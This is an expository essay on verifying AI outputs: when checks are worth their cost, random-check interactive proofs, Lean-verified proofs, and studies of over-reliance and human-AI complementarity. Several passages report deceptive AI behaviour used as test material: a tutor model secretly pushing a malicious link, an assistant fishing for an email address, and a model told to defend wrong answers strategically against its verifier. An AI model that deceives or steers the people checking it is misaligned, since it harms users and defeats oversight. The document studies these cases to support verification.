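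How much this matters depends on the consequences of rejecting a claim. If the claims are leads, the user has lost 285 places to look, which may be tolerable when 680 remain. If they are verdicts that the user must act on, such as whether a road is open, then rejecting a true claim is as much of a mistake as accepting a false one. Sorting then beats accepting everything only when b is larger than a, and this user should accept everything. Often one mistake is worse than the other. A newspaper may do more damage by printing a false caption than by leaving out a true one. The filter removes 35 false claims but also 285 true ones, so it is worth using if believing a false claim is more than about eight times as bad as missing a true one.

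Using an AI as an instrument is a way to raise b. A user who judges captions by how plausible they sound might be right 70% of the time. With a map, a river gauge and an image search, the same user might be right 97% of the time, more often than a chatbot that is right 95% of the time. As chatbots improve, the checks have to improve too. A hurried check can make the result worse.

Iizuka doesn't claim that people can filter this well. Nobody knows whether chatbots give signs of falsehood that people can pick up, and users who unconsciously treat a chatbot as a person may look for the wrong signs. The assumption that users judge true and false claims equally well is also doubtful. Suppose a chatbot's false claims sound as convincing as its true ones, and the user accepts 90% of the true claims but catches only 40% of the false ones. With a = 0.6, about 69% of the claims the user accepts are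 then true, instead of 93%.

### When a check is worth its cost

Better checks usually take longer. A simple rule is to check when

chance that the answer is wrong × chance that the check catches the error × loss from an uncaught error > cost of the check

Suppose the chatbot is wrong about one flood photo in ten, and the fifteen minutes of checks described earlier would catch 80% of its errors. If the user is about to drive to the next town to help, and would waste five hours if the photo is old, checking saves 0.1 × 0.8 × 300 = 24 minutes on average. That is more than the checks take, so the user should check. If the user only plans to mention the flood at dinner, and a mistake would take ten minutes to correct, checking saves less than a minute on average and isn't worthwhile. Checking can also stop being worthwhile if the chatbot is more accurate. If it is wrong only one time in a hundred,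 the checks save the driver 2.4 minutes on average, so the driver may as well accept the verdict.

The rule is easy to misapply to a bundle of checks, because the bundle can be worth doing overall even when some of its checks aren't. Suppose the image search takes one minute and catches half of the errors, while the other checks take fourteen minutes and catch a further 30%. For the driver whose chatbot is wrong one time in ten, the search saves an average of 15 minutes, but the other checks save only 9, so the driver should do only the search. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) gives an exact version of this rule for chains of AI agents, in which one agent can pass on another's mistake. Adding a level of checking is worthwhile only if the extra detection justifies the extra resources it uses. The rule also includes the chance that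 an agent introduces a new error, which checking its inputs can't prevent. People introduce such errors too, for example when they verify a quotation and then misread it.

A worker who catches an error still has to fix it. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who redoes the task by hand after finding a mistake. The gain from catching a mistake is then the value of getting the task right instead of wrong, times the chance that the worker succeeds, minus the time and effort of redoing it. A worker who is slow or bad at the task therefore gains less from checking.

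Their model also separates the worker's gains and losses from the employer's. In their example, the worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the employer gains 14 or loses 12. A worker can therefore rationally skip a check that the employer would want. Huang and colleagues prove that in such a model, a tiny difference in how well two workers detect errors can lead one to check the AI's output and the other to pass it on unread.

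*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates how long to check an AI's work by treating checking as a search in which the chance of having found an error rises with time, but more and more slowly. Suppose an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and ten hours to undo if it escapes. The worker should then check whenever the AI's error rate is above 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. The best checking time is about twelve minutes a draft if 10% of the AI's drafts contain errors, and under a minute if 1% do.

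Both workers let errors through at the same rate, 0.85% of drafts, because the one with the better AI checks less. In this model a better AI makes the work faster but not more accurate, until it is so good that checking is no longer worthwhile. Making errors easier to find does reduce the number that escape, which is an argument for showing users exact quotations and links. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a paper on AI in regulated firms, similarly recommends asking vendors whether their system can indicate when it is wrong and whether a reviewer can trace its citations, because these determine how long a review takes. Even if somebody reviews everything, a tool is worthwhile when checking takes much less time than producing the answer, as in pulling fields out of a document, but not when checking takes nearly as long as deciding.

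All of this requires the worker to know the AI's error rate. In Lijo's example, a worker who thinks the error rate is 1% when it is 10% loses about 34 minutes a draft, including the time spent undoing missed errors. The opposite mistake wastes about 7 minutes, so it is safer to guess high when the error rate is uncertain. Showing that an AI's work can safely go unchecked also takes a lot of effort. To be 95% confident that its error rate is below 0.85%, somebody has to check 352 drafts and find no errors. One user could rarely do this, but a company or a public testing body could do it for many users at once.

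Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked drafts containing nine financial figures. Lijo told the reviewer to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as ten hours lost, so checking every figure was worthwhile when the error rate was above 4.5%. When the reviewer was told the true rate, it almost always checked either everything or nothing, switching from nothing to everything near 4.5%. When it was told the rate was 3% but the true rate was 30%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure survived in 22.5% of the drafts, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The experiment shows how much can depend on one number about the AI's reliability, but it has little bearing on how people behave, since the reviewer was doing arithmetic with times it had been given.

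### Accepting a claim after random checks

Someone checking a single long answer often has no error rate to rely on, and even a low average rate would not reassure them much if the AI might be trying to mislead them this time. Theoretical computer scientists have studied an extreme version of this problem since the 1980s under the name *interactive proofs*. A powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a claim is true, and the verifier asks questions, partly at random. The aim is a procedure in which an honest prover can get a true claim accepted, but a false claim will probably fail whatever the prover does.

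Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, adapt this to a person questioning a language model. Unlike the verifier in the classical theory, the person can make mistakes. Their main example is a conference organiser who has a schedule from the model and its claim that the schedule has no conflicts. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Before the conversation starts, the organiser lists everything that must hold for the claim to be true. Each session has to fit the recorded availability of its speakers and room, and no two sessions that share a speaker or a room may overlap.
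2. The organiser draws one requirement from the list at random and asks the model for the relevant records and times.
3. The organiser compares the answer with the original records, which stay fixed throughout. If the records don't match, or the requirement doesn't hold, the organiser rejects the claim.
4. If the check passes, the organiser adds to a running total of evidence, and accepts the claim once the total reaches a threshold set in advance. Otherwise the organiser draws again. If time runs out, the organiser rejects the claim.

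Suppose the requirement drawn is that Lee's two sessions don't overlap, and the records list Lee's keynote at 10:00 to 10:30 and panel at 10:15 to 10:45. The check fails regardless of what the model writes.

The *false-pass bound* is the highest chance a false claim has of passing one check. If the list has 100 requirements and the schedule violates at least one, a random draw finds a violation at least 1% of the time, so the bound is 99%. If the schedule violates a quarter of them, the bound is 75%. Because the draw is random, these figures don't depend on any belief about the model, and they hold even if it has access to everything except which requirement comes next.

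The organiser may misread a timetable. If q is the bound for perfect checking and the organiser carries out each check correctly with probability at least c, the bound becomes 1 − c(1 − q). With q = 0.75 and c = 0.9, it rises from 0.75 to 0.775. This assumes the worst case, in which every check done incorrectly counts as a pass.

The evidence total starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies it by 1 divided by the bound, and a failed check drops it to zero. For a 5% error target, the organiser accepts the claim if the total reaches 1 / 0.05 = 20. When the claim is false, the total doesn't grow on average. A quantity that starts at 1, never goes below zero and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20, so the organiser will accept a false claim at most 5% of the time, however cleverly the model adapts its answers.

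With a bound of 0.75, each pass multiplies the total by 4/3. The total is 17.8 after ten passes and 23.7 after eleven, so eleven are enough. The table shows this case and three others.

| Bad items on the list | How often the person checks correctly | False-pass bound | Passed checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | Always | 0.75 | 11 |
| 1 in 4 | 90% of the time | 0.775 | 12 |
| 1 in 20 | Always | 0.95 | 59 |
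| 1 in 100 | 90% of the time | 0.991 | 332 |

Random checks are better at finding widespread errors than rare ones. If one item in a list of twenty is bad, 59 random draws are far more work than checking all twenty, because the organiser keeps drawing items they have already seen. Checking every item once also shows for certain whether any are bad, provided the organiser makes no mistakes. The case with 100 requirements is Zhang and colleagues' own example, a ten-session conference. They point out that no organiser with time for twenty rounds could come close to 332.

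The person also has to decide which false claims they want to rule out. Suppose a reader checks eleven randomly chosen citations from a chatbot's 200-citation report, and all eleven support the text. A report with a quarter of its citations wrong would pass this test only about 4% of the time. A report with two wrong citations would pass about 90% of the time, so the reader has learned that the report isn't full of bad citations but very little about whether it has a few. How sure the reader should be that the report is sound also depends on how common bad reports are, so the 4% figure doesn't mean the reader can be 96% sure.

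True claims can also fail, because each extra check is another chance for the organiser to make a mistake. If the organiser checks correctly 90% of the time, the probability of making no mistakes in twelve checks is 28% (assuming the checks don't affect each other), and the theory doesn't guarantee that a true claim will be accepted more often than that. At 99% per check, eleven checks are enough, and the probability of making no mistakes is about 90%. Anyone using this procedure should therefore make each check very easy, for example by putting the two timetable entries side by side.

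Splitting a hard check into easy ones can make it more reliable. Zhang and colleagues consider a person checking the product of two 20-by-20 tables of numbers (matrices), and compare repeating the whole multiplication with using a method that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977. In Freivalds's method, the person multiplies both sides of the equation by a random column of zeros and ones and sees whether the results agree. Each test takes less work than the full multiplication and exposes a wrong product at least half of the time. With the same total effort, five tests keep the chance of accepting a wrong product below 3.3%, while repeating the multiplication leaves it at up to 6.2%, because the person is more likely to slip in the long calculation. Zhang and colleagues assumed these human error rates rather than measuring them.

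### Who writes the list

The guarantee fails if the AI chooses what to check. If the model wrote the list and left out Lee's two sessions, the organiser could check every item on it without finding the conflict. The organiser must therefore finish the list before the conversation, so that nothing the model writes can change it.

Even with a good list, the model's answers could steer the organiser by making some entries look suspicious and others dull. Zhang and colleagues let the organiser follow up whatever seems odd as long as a fixed share of the questions are still drawn at random from the full list, but each passed check is then weaker evidence. If one question in five is random, the ten-session conference needs 1,663 passed checks.

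An AI's suggestions can still serve as leads, and a single failed check, such as a church tower on the wrong side of the bridge, is enough to reject the caption of the flood photo. But even if everything on the chatbot's list checks out, something may still be wrong, because the chatbot may have left off the one check that would have failed. A conference schedule also has a complete list of requirements, whereas nobody can list everything that would have to be true for a photo to be genuine, so the 5% guarantee has no obvious equivalent for photos. And a perfect match with the records doesn't help if the records are wrong.

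Nobody has yet tested the procedure on people. Zhang and colleagues report simulations in which one language model answered questions and a second challenged it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, the answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted from Claude Sonnet 4.6 without revision were correct 93.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the rest. A pair of OpenAI models gave a similar result. With a pair of Google models, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

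On harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the Haiku verifier accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers and only 25% of its right ones, so its approval did not indicate that an answer was right. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better as the verifier for GPT-5.5 on the same questions, accepting 37% of wrong first answers and 73% of right ones. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer on GPQA, Haiku accepted it in 6% of runs, or 9% when they also told Sonnet to be strategic. The verifiers in these simulations did not choose anything at random or keep a total of the evidence, so the results apply to ordinary back-and-forth questioning and don't test the guarantee. They suggest that questioning an AI works less well when the questioner can't judge the answers.

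### Proofs that a machine checks

In some parts of mathematics, a program can do the checking, which makes the false-pass bound practically zero. People or AI systems can write definitions, theorems and proofs in a language called Lean, which is precise enough for a program to verify every step. Lean rejects a proof if any step doesn't follow, so a single pass is enough, whether or not the proof's author is honest.

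A recent example is the proof that VP ≠ VNP, which had been an open problem since the late 1970s. The determinant and the permanent are numbers computed from a square table of numbers by formulas that differ only in their plus and minus signs. Leslie Valiant conjectured that, although the determinant can be computed quickly, the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes how Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs by AI on the same day in November. Both come with Lean versions, which Aaronson says certify them well beyond what mathematicians normally demand of a journal article. Anthropic's has about 73,000 lines of Lean, according to *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

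People don't even need to be able to read such a proof. Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis only as Lean code, which runs to millions of lines. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the organisation behind Lean and the Mathlib Initiative confirmed it the next day and expressed "full confidence" in it. Nobody has to take the AI's word that the theorem is true. Mathematicians who hoped to learn from the proof are less happy, because they have again been given a verdict without understanding.

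People who rely on proofs checked in Lean have to trust Lean. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority", since Friedman hasn't studied the proofs. That is fair, though the authority is a checking program that many people have examined, not the AI that wrote the proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, mentions a past bug that affected Lean's soundness and recommends running some tests before relying on Lean code that an AI wrote. Proofs that haven't been checked in Lean can be wrong too. OpenAI released 722 papers in October, about 45% of them with Lean code, and has since retracted three that hadn't been through Lean because of a sign error.

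Lean can't check whether the theorem in the code is the one people care about. An author might leave out a condition or define a term differently. Some slips are harmless because they make the theorem false, so it can't be proved. For example, in number systems where 1 + 1 = 0, plus and minus are the same and the permanent equals the determinant, so an attempt to prove that the permanent is hard there would fail. Other slips make the theorem easier to prove. Valiant's conjecture allows calculations to use constants as well as the numbers in the table. If somebody forgot to include constants in the Lean definition, Lean would accept a proof that covers fewer ways of calculating the permanent, and the result would still be called VP ≠ VNP.

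Somebody who knows the subject therefore has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses, which is usually a small job compared with reading the proof. If the wording differs slightly between the code and the paper, the reader has to work out whether the difference changes what the theorem claims. A slight difference doesn't in itself show that anything is wrong, though Aaronson expects people to use such differences as an excuse to dismiss the proofs.

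## Experiments that show people AI evidence or AI conclusions

Experiments can measure how often people catch an AI's mistakes, which anyone deciding how to use its answers needs to know. Researchers give people questions with known answers and vary what the AI shows them, such as quoted passages, an explanation or a verdict. The most informative experiments report accuracy separately for questions the AI got right and questions it got wrong, because a display can help a lot when the AI is right and do a lot of harm when it is wrong, and an average hides both effects.

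### Passages or an explanation

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared search results with ChatGPT's explanations as aids to fact-checking. Eighty crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, each judged 20 claims, half of them false. Other crowd workers had written the claims from Wikipedia to try to fool readers. One group saw only the claims. Another also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs picked out by a search program for each claim, and a third saw a short explanation that ChatGPT wrote from the same paragraphs. Each explanation included a verdict, which was right for 78% of the claims.

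People who read the passages judged 73% of the claims correctly, and people who read the explanations 74%, compared with 59% for those who saw only the claims. The explanations took about one minute per claim and the passages two and a half, so on average the explanation looks like the better tool. The picture changes when the claims are split by whether ChatGPT's verdict was right:

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
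|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| An explanation with a verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and an explanation | 87% | 43% |
| One explanation for each side | 73% | 56% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation were right less often than chance and less often than people with no help, which is over-reliance in the strict sense. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it included quotes from the passages, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic. They spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the right ones, which suggests that they rarely noticed anything odd. Those who caught a mistake had most often noticed a contradiction, such as a verdict of "false" followed by facts that supported the claim.

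Giving people the passages as well as ChatGPT's explanation didn't stop them from over-relying on it. They took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they probably read the passages, but on claims ChatGPT got wrong they still did worse than people who had only the passages. Giving people explanations for both sides removed the over-reliance, but also much of the benefit when ChatGPT was right. ChatGPT could produce good arguments for false claims. Bad arguments were a useful clue, and sometimes ChatGPT ended up agreeing with the other side.

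The passages were incomplete for nearly one claim in five, because the search program had missed at least one sentence that people needed, and accuracy was lower on those claims. Each group had only 16 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Someone who copied every ChatGPT verdict would have been right about 78% of the time, more often than the people who read its explanations and decided for themselves.

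### Accepting the confident answers

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), mostly at Google DeepMind, asked what people can add when the AI is already more accurate than they are. The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained raters had judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority judgement as the truth.

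The team then trained a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model to check such sentences. It works in five steps:

1. It splits the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web for pages that support or contradict each claim.
3. It selects quotations from the results, which match the web pages word for word.
4. It explains whether the quotations support each claim.
5. It rates each claim and then the whole sentence.

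For a sentence about strawberries as a source of vitamin C, for instance, the output might include one quotation on how much vitamin C adults need daily and another on how much 100 grams of strawberries contain. The explanation combines the two figures, and the rating follows from them.

The team ran the checker 50 times on each sentence, threw out badly formatted outputs, and took the most common rating as the checker's answer. The checker's confidence was the share of runs that gave that rating. For example, if 60% of the runs rated a sentence accurate, the answer was "accurate" with a confidence of 0.6.

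On the whole set of sentences, the checker was right 87.7% of the time. Crowd workers who could search the web but had no help from the checker did clearly worse. They were right 75.1% of the time individually, and 80.6% of the time when the team took a majority vote among the five or six people who had rated each sentence.

The team then tried *confidence-based routing*, accepting the AI's answer when its confidence was high and sending the other cases to people. With a confidence cut-off of 0.62, people decided 280 sentences and the AI decided the other 1,638. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority answer from people was right 71.3% of the time. Using people's answers for these sentences made about 30 more answers correct and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The combination did better than either people or the AI alone, which researchers call *complementarity*.

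Routing worked because the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy, and because the sentences that were hard for the AI were not equally hard for people. The AI was right about 92% of the time on the sentences it kept. Routing helps little where either condition fails. The team chose the cut-off using results from the same 1,918 sentences, so the gain might be somewhat smaller on new ones.

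### Ten groups and 280 difficult sentences

Jain and colleagues next asked whether the AI assistant could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. This is a demanding test because the assistant is less accurate than the people on these sentences. They divided crowd workers into ten groups of about 72. One group worked without the assistant. One saw its search results, and another saw the search results and the quotations it had selected, which is evidence-only assistance. Six groups saw combinations of its evidence and reasoning, its ratings and its confidence. The last group saw two full outputs that argued for opposite ratings, much like a one-round debate.

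| What people saw | All 280 sentences | AI's rating right | AI's rating wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and ratings | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two opposing outputs | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row and does not appear in the paper. One of the paper's charts shows the unaided group at 69.3% overall, but the appendix lists 67.3%, which is the one that fits the group's results on the two kinds of sentence.

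Evidence-only assistance was the only kind that clearly raised overall accuracy. It helped when the AI's rating was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and ratings raised accuracy much more when the AI was right but lowered it substantially when the AI was wrong, so the effects nearly cancelled out. People also over-relied on ratings shown with a confidence score, even without the reasoning. A rating on its own had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance.

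The case against showing ratings and reasoning together is stronger than the case for showing evidence. If the quotations made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 67.3% and 73.3% would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Because the experiment tested nine kinds of assistance, one such result is weaker evidence than it would be alone. People with evidence-only assistance did significantly better than those who saw ratings with confidence or two opposing outputs, but not significantly better than the other groups. The harm from wrong ratings with reasoning was far too large to plausibly be due to chance.

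This happened even though every version of the assistant came with a warning that the information could be misleading and labelled its ratings as possibly incorrect. Offering people more money for accuracy didn't help much either. In a further test, people could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. This made unaided people more accurate on the sentences the AI had got wrong (67% instead of 61%), but people who saw the AI's reasoning and ratings still did much worse than unaided people on those sentences.

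"Wrong" here refers only to the AI's final rating. The AI may have found a good quotation but drawn the wrong conclusion from it, in which case the quotation would help a person reach the right one. This may be why people with evidence did no worse on the sentences the AI got wrong. The experiment doesn't show what happens when the quotations themselves are misleading, for example because the AI found only pages that repeat the same error.

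### What practice changed

When people with evidence-only assistance decided the 280 sentences by majority vote, the overall accuracy of routing reached 91.3%, two points higher than with unaided people. Some of this gain may have come from practice. The unaided ratings came from the first round, but the team opened the assisted round to everyone who had taken part before, in order to collect enough ratings for a majority vote.

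A later wave of experiments suggests that showing evidence to practised raters helped little. By then, unaided individuals were right about 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Routing the difficult sentences to these raters gave 90.3% accuracy without assistance and 90.5% with evidence. When individual raters saw all of the assistant's output, including its ratings and confidence, their accuracy on the difficult sentences fell from 74.1% to 70.0%. Presumably the raters had become good at finding evidence themselves, so the assistant's quotations added little, but its mistaken ratings could still mislead them.

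The waves aren't fully comparable, since the later one had fewer ratings per sentence, which makes a majority vote less accurate. Routing helped in every wave, while evidence-only assistance helped only less practised raters. All the raters were crowd workers judging one sentence at a time with a single assistant. A journalist checking a long report might benefit more from ready-made quotations, because finding them for forty statements takes hours. But a journalist might also benefit less, because journalists are better at searching.

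### How accurate the AI has to be

Si's and Jain's experiments used different models and claims, but a simple calculation gives similar results for both. Suppose people's accuracy stays at the levels in the two tables and only the AI's accuracy changes. In Jain's experiment, people who see only the evidence are right 79.3% of the time when the AI is right and 64.0% when it is wrong. If the AI is right half the time, they are right about 72% of the time overall, compared with about 66% for people who also see the reasoning and ratings. If the AI is right 90% of the time, people are right about 78% of the time with only the evidence and about 82% with the reasoning and ratings as well, but someone who always accepts the AI's answer is right 90% of the time.

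The table shows which choice gives the highest accuracy.

| Best choice | Si and colleagues' figures | Jain and colleagues' figures |
|---|---|---|
| Show people evidence only | AI right less than 70% of the time | AI right less than 74% of the time |
| Show people the verdict and the reasons | 70% to 73% | 74% to 76% |
| Accept the AI's answer | More than 73% | More than 76% |

The most common design, in which a person sees the AI's conclusion and reasons and then decides, is the most accurate of the three only within a very narrow range of AI accuracy. When the AI is less accurate than that, its conclusion misleads people too often, and when it is more accurate, people reject too many of its correct answers. This explains why routing and evidence-only assistance work well together. Jain's checker was right about 88% of the time overall but only 60.5% when its confidence was low, so it made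 sense to accept most of its answers and show people evidence for the rest.

These thresholds are rough because Jain and colleagues measured people's accuracy only on difficult sentences, and it might well change with a better AI, whose remaining mistakes could be harder to spot. The calculation also leaves out the time people spend and the need some of them have for reasons they can give to others. Still, it suggests that as AI systems improve, the choice will more often be between accepting an answer and investigating it independently, and reading the AI's argument to see whether it sounds right will less often be a good option.

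### Explanations that people can check

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an AI's explanation improves people's decisions only as far as it lets them verify the answer. They think explanations often fail to help because most describe how the AI reached its answer. For example, an explanation might highlight the words in a review that made the AI classify it as fake, but they argue that this doesn't help someone decide whether the review is fake.

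Their best example is a maze. The AI's answer is that a route exists from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, the person must either trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws its route, the person can follow the line to see whether it crosses a wall. This is much quicker than solving the maze, and the person can catch the AI's mistakes even if the AI is worse at mazes than they are. But a line that crosses a wall shows only that this route fails, and there may be another one.

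Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In all five where they judged that the explanation let people check the AI's answer, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. These five include trivia questions with supporting text, and mazes. Only three of the other 24 had this result, and in those three, people did just as well when they saw the AI's answer and confidence without the explanation. However, Fok and Weld sorted the explanations after the results were public, so a borderline case could easily have ended up in whichever group fit their theory.

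The theory helps explain why quotations worked better than the AI's reasoning in Jain's experiment. A reader can compare a claim with a quotation, but not with a summary such as "multiple sources confirm this". But the theory doesn't explain why people who saw the reasoning and ratings alongside the same quotations did worse on the sentences the AI got wrong. Si's participants also did worse with passages and an explanation than with passages alone. Even when people can check an answer, a conclusion on the same screen seems to make them less likely to do so, or to make them interpret the evidence in its favour.

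*Show me the evidence* (Warren and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. The experiment used the fact-checking display described earlier, with two passages of evidence behind buttons, but showed only some participants an explanation of the evidence. Those who saw the explanation did not follow wrong verdicts more often than those who didn't. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* adds that most participants made good use of the evidence, with 64% opening both passages for every claim and only three people never opening any.

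That makes an explanation tied closely to evidence look safer than ChatGPT's explanations in 2023. However, since everyone saw the verdict, the experiment can't show how much harm the verdict itself did. Two passages behind two buttons are also much easier to check than the sources of an ordinary chatbot answer. Warren and colleagues warn that an AI could mislead people very effectively with the same kind of explanation, by picking only the evidence that suits its conclusion.

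### Making people think first

If people stop thinking when they see an answer, an interface could make them think beforehand. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of doing this, called cognitive forcing functions. Participants looked at a photo of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. They could get help from a simulated AI that named the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary version, the AI's suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In the other three, people had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

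On the meals where the AI was wrong, people without any AI picked the right ingredient 49% of the time. This fell to 8% with the ordinary version and 27% with the forcing functions, which recovered about half of the loss. The three forcing functions (committing to an answer in advance, waiting, and clicking) did not clearly differ in how well they worked.

Across all the meals, the forcing functions made practically no difference to accuracy. People picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with them and 56% with the ordinary version, compared with 42% with no AI. Since people caught more of the AI's mistakes with the forcing functions but were no more accurate overall, they must also have rejected more of its correct suggestions. Again, someone who always followed the AI would have done better than any of the groups, picking the right ingredient 75% of the time.

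People trusted the AI slightly more in the ordinary version, though the difference could be due to chance. Those who trusted it more were more likely to follow its mistakes when picking the ingredient. Someone asking a chatbot about a flood photo could do the equivalent by writing down a guess and a reason first. This should help most when the chatbot is likely to be wrong, and may do harm when it is likely to be right.

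### Two candidate answers or smaller questions

In May 2026, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested these ideas with a larger team and a wider range of tasks. Its lead author, Rishub Jain, was also one of two first authors on the Google DeepMind study, so this isn't a wholly independent replication. The team collected 1,886 questions on general knowledge, difficult science, long stories and logic puzzles, as well as conversations in which an AI assistant may have been trying to deceive someone. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. 420 crowd workers answered without seeing its answers, though they could use the internet and other AI tools as long as they didn't rely on those tools alone.

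On the 952 questions set aside for testing, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and the majority answer from people was right 49.9% of the time. Routing questions by confidence raised accuracy to 69.3%, about four more correct answers than GPT-5-mini alone. The study was far too small to rule out chance as the explanation for a difference of that size.

The gain was limited partly because people were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect routing would have reached no more than about 78%. The AI's confidence was also often a poor guide to which questions those were, and when the AI is confidently wrong, the question doesn't go to the people who could have corrected it. On the conversations that might involve deception, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. This is unfortunate because people and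 the AI made very different mistakes there. In one set of conversations, people tended to notice when an assistant was trying to get a researcher's email address, while the AI noticed suspicious links.

The team also tried two kinds of assistance on the questions where the AI was least confident, 122 of which were in the test set. In the first, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. This raised the accuracy of individuals from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. The gain came mainly from questions the AI got right, where accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On questions it got wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, an increase that could be due to chance.

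Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, because people adopted the AI's suggestion 61% of the time even when it was wrong. But they did no worse on those questions than people without assistance, so they didn't over-rely on the AI in the sense of losing accuracy by following it. The two answers didn't help people much when the AI's preferred answer was wrong, perhaps partly because people tended to fix on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

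In the other kind of assistance, GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine smaller ones and proposed an answer to each. People had to answer the roughly one-fifth for which its confidence was below 0.8, and the AI then combined the answers into a final one. This worked well for the 20 factual questions in the test set that required several separate lookups, such as one about a politician who took up a post in the year of some other event. The method got 55% of them right, compared with 45% for the majority answer of people working alone and 30% for the AI alone.

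The method produced no correct answers on deception. In one conversation, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split this case into ten questions about gardening, the topic of the conversation, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. On graduate-level science questions, the method got one of 12 right, while unaided people got six. In some of those failures, the AI had been highly confident about every part. Over all 122 questions, people were slightly less accurate with splitting than with no assistance.

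Smaller questions are easier to check, but the AI chose them, so people never saw the one that mattered. A list of checks that an AI writes for its own answer has the same weakness. A person could probably have avoided the gardening problem by writing the first question themselves.

### Pairs compared with the better partner

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examines whether people and AI systems usually do better together. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. It reports differences in performance as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by how much performance varies. Values around 0.2 count as small and around 0.5 as medium.

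On average, people with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23). The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a clear difference.

One group of experiments in the meta-analysis gave people different tasks with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. When classifying pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. This would explain why people judging the hotel reviews overruled an AI that was more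 accurate than they were, and so did worse than the AI alone.

Most of those experiments used AI systems from before ChatGPT. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, and found much the same pattern. People with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but in the 171 results that allowed the comparison, they did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35). Results tended to be better when the person and the AI did different parts of a task, although those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

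*AutoAnalysis* is itself an example of accepting an AI's work after limited checks. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The authors checked 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI from a different model family checked a further sample. The results agree with those from 2024, which is reassuring because the two sets of studies are almost entirely different. But *AutoAnalysis* acknowledges that this agreement can't rule out errors that AI systems share.

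*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) gives a mathematical account of how a better AI can make a person and an AI less accurate as a pair. A rational person who combined their own evidence with the AI's would never do worse than either alone, but real people may ignore how much the evidence overlaps. If a chatbot judged the flood photo mainly by its caption, and the user also found the caption convincing, their agreement adds almost no evidence, but the user may feel twice as sure. The model predicts that the pair, the person alone, or the AI alone will do best, depending on the overlap and on how capable the AI is. In the paper's test, GPT-4o fell in the region where the model predicts that the AI alone will beat the pair. The weaker Llama-3.1-8b was on the border between that region and the one where the pair does best.

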